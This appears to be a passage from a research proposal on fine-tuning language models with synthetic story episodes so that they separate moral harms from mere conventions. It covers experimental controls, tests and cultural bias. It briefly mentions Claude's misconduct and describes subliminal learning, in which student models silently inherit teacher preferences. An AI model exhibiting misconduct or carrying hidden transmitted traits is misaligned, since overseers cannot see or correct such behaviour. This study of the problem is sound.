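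How often the characters disagree also matters. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyze a mathematical model of agents that learn to choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. With enough experience, the agents choose each action as often as their environment rewards it. If a language model learned in the same way from stories in which a tenth of the bystanders approve of permitted pushing, it might approve of it a tenth of the time. Brennan and colleagues warn that an environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as good conduct if it is badly designed. They propose an experiment on language models but have not run it.

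Research on children offers some guidance about the format. Gasser and colleagues found weak and inconsistent evidence that children become more honest or generous after hearing a story with a moral. Young children often miss the moral. In one study that Gasser and colleagues describe, participants read stories about fairness and then chose which of four short texts was most similar. Only 11% of third graders picked the text with the same theme, compared with 91% of adults. The third graders mostly picked the one with the same plot.

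Children's social reasoning seems to develop more when they criticize or clarify each other's arguments than when they only repeat what the other person said. Four- to six-year-olds also justify their opinions more often to other children than to their mothers, and they give in to their mothers sooner. This suggests that characters in the episodes should argue about whether the principal's permission settles the matter, and that no narrator should give the answer at the end.

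Results from third graders may not apply to language models, though, and stories about admirable AIs did reduce Claude's misconduct. When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote documents about Claude's values as chats, the model learned facts about those values less well from the chats than from the documents. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. It would be sensible to write the episodes as stories or transcripts, and not only as a user's questions with an assistant's replies.

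### A controlled experiment

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* They trained small models on one body of text and then on a second, in English, that left unclear whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. (In "Dogs on the donkey play", the subject is "dogs" and the nearest noun is "donkey".) The first text came in two versions of equal length. One also left the rule unclear, while half the sentences in the other helped to settle it.

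After training on the unclear version, the models did little better than guessing. When both texts were in English, the helpful version raised accuracy on the main test from 56% to 61%. When the first text was in German, the gain was less than two percentage points. The gains almost disappeared when the two texts shared no vocabulary. These models were tiny and trained from scratch, but the result suggests that evidence from one setting may carry over only weakly to another that shares few of its words.

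An experiment on moral and conventional rules could start with copies of one open-weight model and fine-tune each on a different set.

| Training set | Contents | What a comparison with the separating episodes would show |
|---|---|---|
| Separating episodes | All eight versions of each scene, with people's reactions | |
| Ordinary episodes | Similar scenes and reactions, but every harmful act is against a rule and no rule changes | Whether it matters that harm and prohibition come apart |
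| Verdicts alone | The eight versions in a sentence or two, each labeled with its verdict | Whether the reactions add anything |
| Stated reasons | Explanations of why permission affects a dress code but not an injury | Whether a model learns more from reasons than from reactions |
| Unrelated dialogue | Conversations about topics such as cooking, from the same writing model | Whether any text from that model has the same effect |

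In the separating episodes, a victim may say "that hurt", but nobody should explain why permission doesn't excuse the act, because then the first set would also include the reasons. Another set could add arguments between characters, to test whether they help models as they seem to help children.

The sets need to be the same size. In 2020, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* reported that examples that people had carefully edited improved a model, but no more than a similar amount of ordinary data did. Equal size is hard to define because a verdict is much shorter than a story, so a verdict set with the same number of tokens would cover many more cases. Researchers should therefore compare the sets twice, once with equal numbers of tokens and once with equal numbers of cases. They should also train many copies of the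 model on each set with different random seeds and report every run, since an average could hide a split like the one Qin and colleagues found.

In experiments by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, training on moral cases helped mainly with similar new cases, so the tests need to include situations other than swings and pajamas.

Some tests should use invented acts, as Smetana's study did. For example, Tovi "brells" Sann, and Sann can't feel her fingers until evening. Tovi also "dorps" at supper, which the family doesn't allow. The tester then says the head of the family has permitted both acts.

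In tests with reversed authority, the person in charge permits something harmful and forbids something kind. For example, a coach might tell players they may trip each other but may not help up anyone who falls.

Agentic tasks test what a model does. Suppose a model handles a company's messages. A manager approves sending an employee's medical file to the whole office and drops the rule that every message must end with a signature. The model should refuse to send the file but accept messages without signatures.

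The harm should sometimes be indirect. *CORDA* (2026) tested whether models can apply a stated order of moral priorities, and found that they followed the order more readily when they would cause harm by pulling a lever than when they would cause it more directly. It concludes that a model's tendency to avoid harm in familiar scenarios doesn't show that its moral judgment is reliable. The tests should therefore include cases like the dentist's, in which causing pain is justified.

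Testers should score each interview question, severity and conduct separately. For permission, they could give credit for a pair only when a model still condemns the harmful act and accepts the harmless one. A model that condemns everything would get half the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

Several results would count against the proposal, and researchers should write them down before they begin:

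- The ordinary episodes work as well as the separating ones. The separation would then be unnecessary.
- The verdicts alone work as well on invented acts and agentic tasks. The reactions would then add nothing.
- The trained model rejects permission for harmless acts as well. It would have learned to distrust authority in general.
- The improvement appears in stories but not in conduct, or only in settings from the training data.

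Later training might undo even a clear success. In the mathematical model by Brennan and colleagues, agents that learn in an environment that rewards good conduct eventually lose what they learned if later training rewards only task completion. More experience in the first environment delays this loss but does not prevent it. The researchers should therefore continue training each model on ordinary tasks and then repeat the tests.

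### Copying the model that writes the episodes

A language model would have to write most of the episodes, and it can only write good ones if it already distinguishes moral rules from conventions. A skeptic could say that this is just distillation, with the trained model learning to imitate the other model's output rather than learning from interaction.

A student model can also imitate traits of its teacher that don't appear in the training text. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) told models to favor a particular animal or person, then had them write lists of numbers or chess moves. Students trained on these lists often picked up the preference. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student whose teacher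 had no such instruction. A Ministral model showed almost no effect. A model trained on episodes could therefore become more principled for reasons unrelated to what happens in them.

The set of unrelated dialogue would help to detect this hidden transmission, as long as its writer had the same instructions about moral rules as the writer of the episodes. Researchers could also use a writing model from a different family, because earlier research, as Clarke and colleagues note, found that the transmission requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Or they could let a simple simulated world determine who gets hurt, so that the language model only describes the outcome.

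These precautions wouldn't rule out ordinary distillation, but the episodes could still be useful if it occurred. Models can often describe moral distinctions that they don't act on, and a student might learn to act on a distinction that its teacher only describes. A more serious limitation is that the student would probably inherit the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher treats a sergeant's orders as an excuse for a beating, the bystanders in its stories will too. People would need to check a sample of the episodes, especially those in which harm is permitted.

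### Tears and complaints as shortcuts

Stories convey pain only through words, so a model might learn to condemn any act that appears near "cried" or "hurt". In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of emotional wording by adding phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of everyday acts, without changing the acts. Positive feelings generally made models more lenient and negative ones made them harsher. On one dataset, the added feelings reversed how models ranked a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases. People's judgments didn't shift in this systematic way.

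The study shows that a model can respond to an emotional word that has no bearing on the verdict, though the effect was much smaller in the most capable models. The feelings belonged to the person describing their own act, so the study doesn't show that models overreact to victims' pain.

A text-trained model has to use textual cues, but it should work out from the whole story that somebody is worse off rather than react to a particular word. Some episodes should therefore include harm without any emotional language, such as a stolen wage that the victim discovers a month later. Others should include tears without a wrong, such as a child crying after losing a fair race. If the model's verdicts still depended on whether someone cried after this training, the objection would be correct.

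Complaints are a similar shortcut, and models may already be inclined to take it. According to *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rate a victim's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale than that of someone in the same story who wasn't a victim, generally at least as large a difference as people show. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the point of view from which a personal conflict was told reversed 24.3% of verdicts, while superficial edits reversed 7.5%, about as many as when the models judged the same text again.

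The episodes with silent victims and unfounded complaints should counteract this, but training a model to resist a cue can also make it give the cue too little weight when it is useful. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied four methods that train a model to give the same answer with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made wrong hints less effective, but correct hints lost about as much influence, because the models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to judge them. The training usually worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options, because in training it had always come before the question.

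A model trained on these episodes could fail in the same way, by ignoring complaints from people who are actually hurt or permission that does change a dress code. Tests need to include justified and unjustified complaints, along with relevant and irrelevant permission, and vary where in the story each appears.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Someone has to fill in the first column of the table of eight versions before a model can write any episodes. A designer in Chicago would probably write "no" for a widow who eats fish, while many of Shweder's interviewees in Bhubaneswar would write "yes". Thousands of episodes in which nobody objects to her eating fish would teach "no" as if it followed from the principle. Saim and Jiang cite earlier criticism that models trained on collections of moral judgments can take on the labelers' biases. Synthetic data could make this worse, because a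 few people's instructions might determine every reaction.

Designers can't avoid this choice, but they can limit its effects. They could reserve the clear episodes for injuries, thefts and broken promises, which people in very different places recognize as harm. In disputed cases, the characters could disagree about the facts, with one believing that the husband's spirit suffers and another doubting it, and the story could leave the disagreement unresolved. People from several societies could write or correct the reactions, and the designers could publish their instructions so others can see which judgments they built in.

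Publishing the instructions would also allow a direct test of how much these choices matter. Two groups from different societies could each fill in the first column for the same scenes, and researchers could train a model on each version. If the models' answers differed only on acts like eating fish, the designers' culture would have affected what the models treat as fact. If the answers also differed on whether a principal can make it all right to push someone off a swing, that culture would have affected the principle itself.
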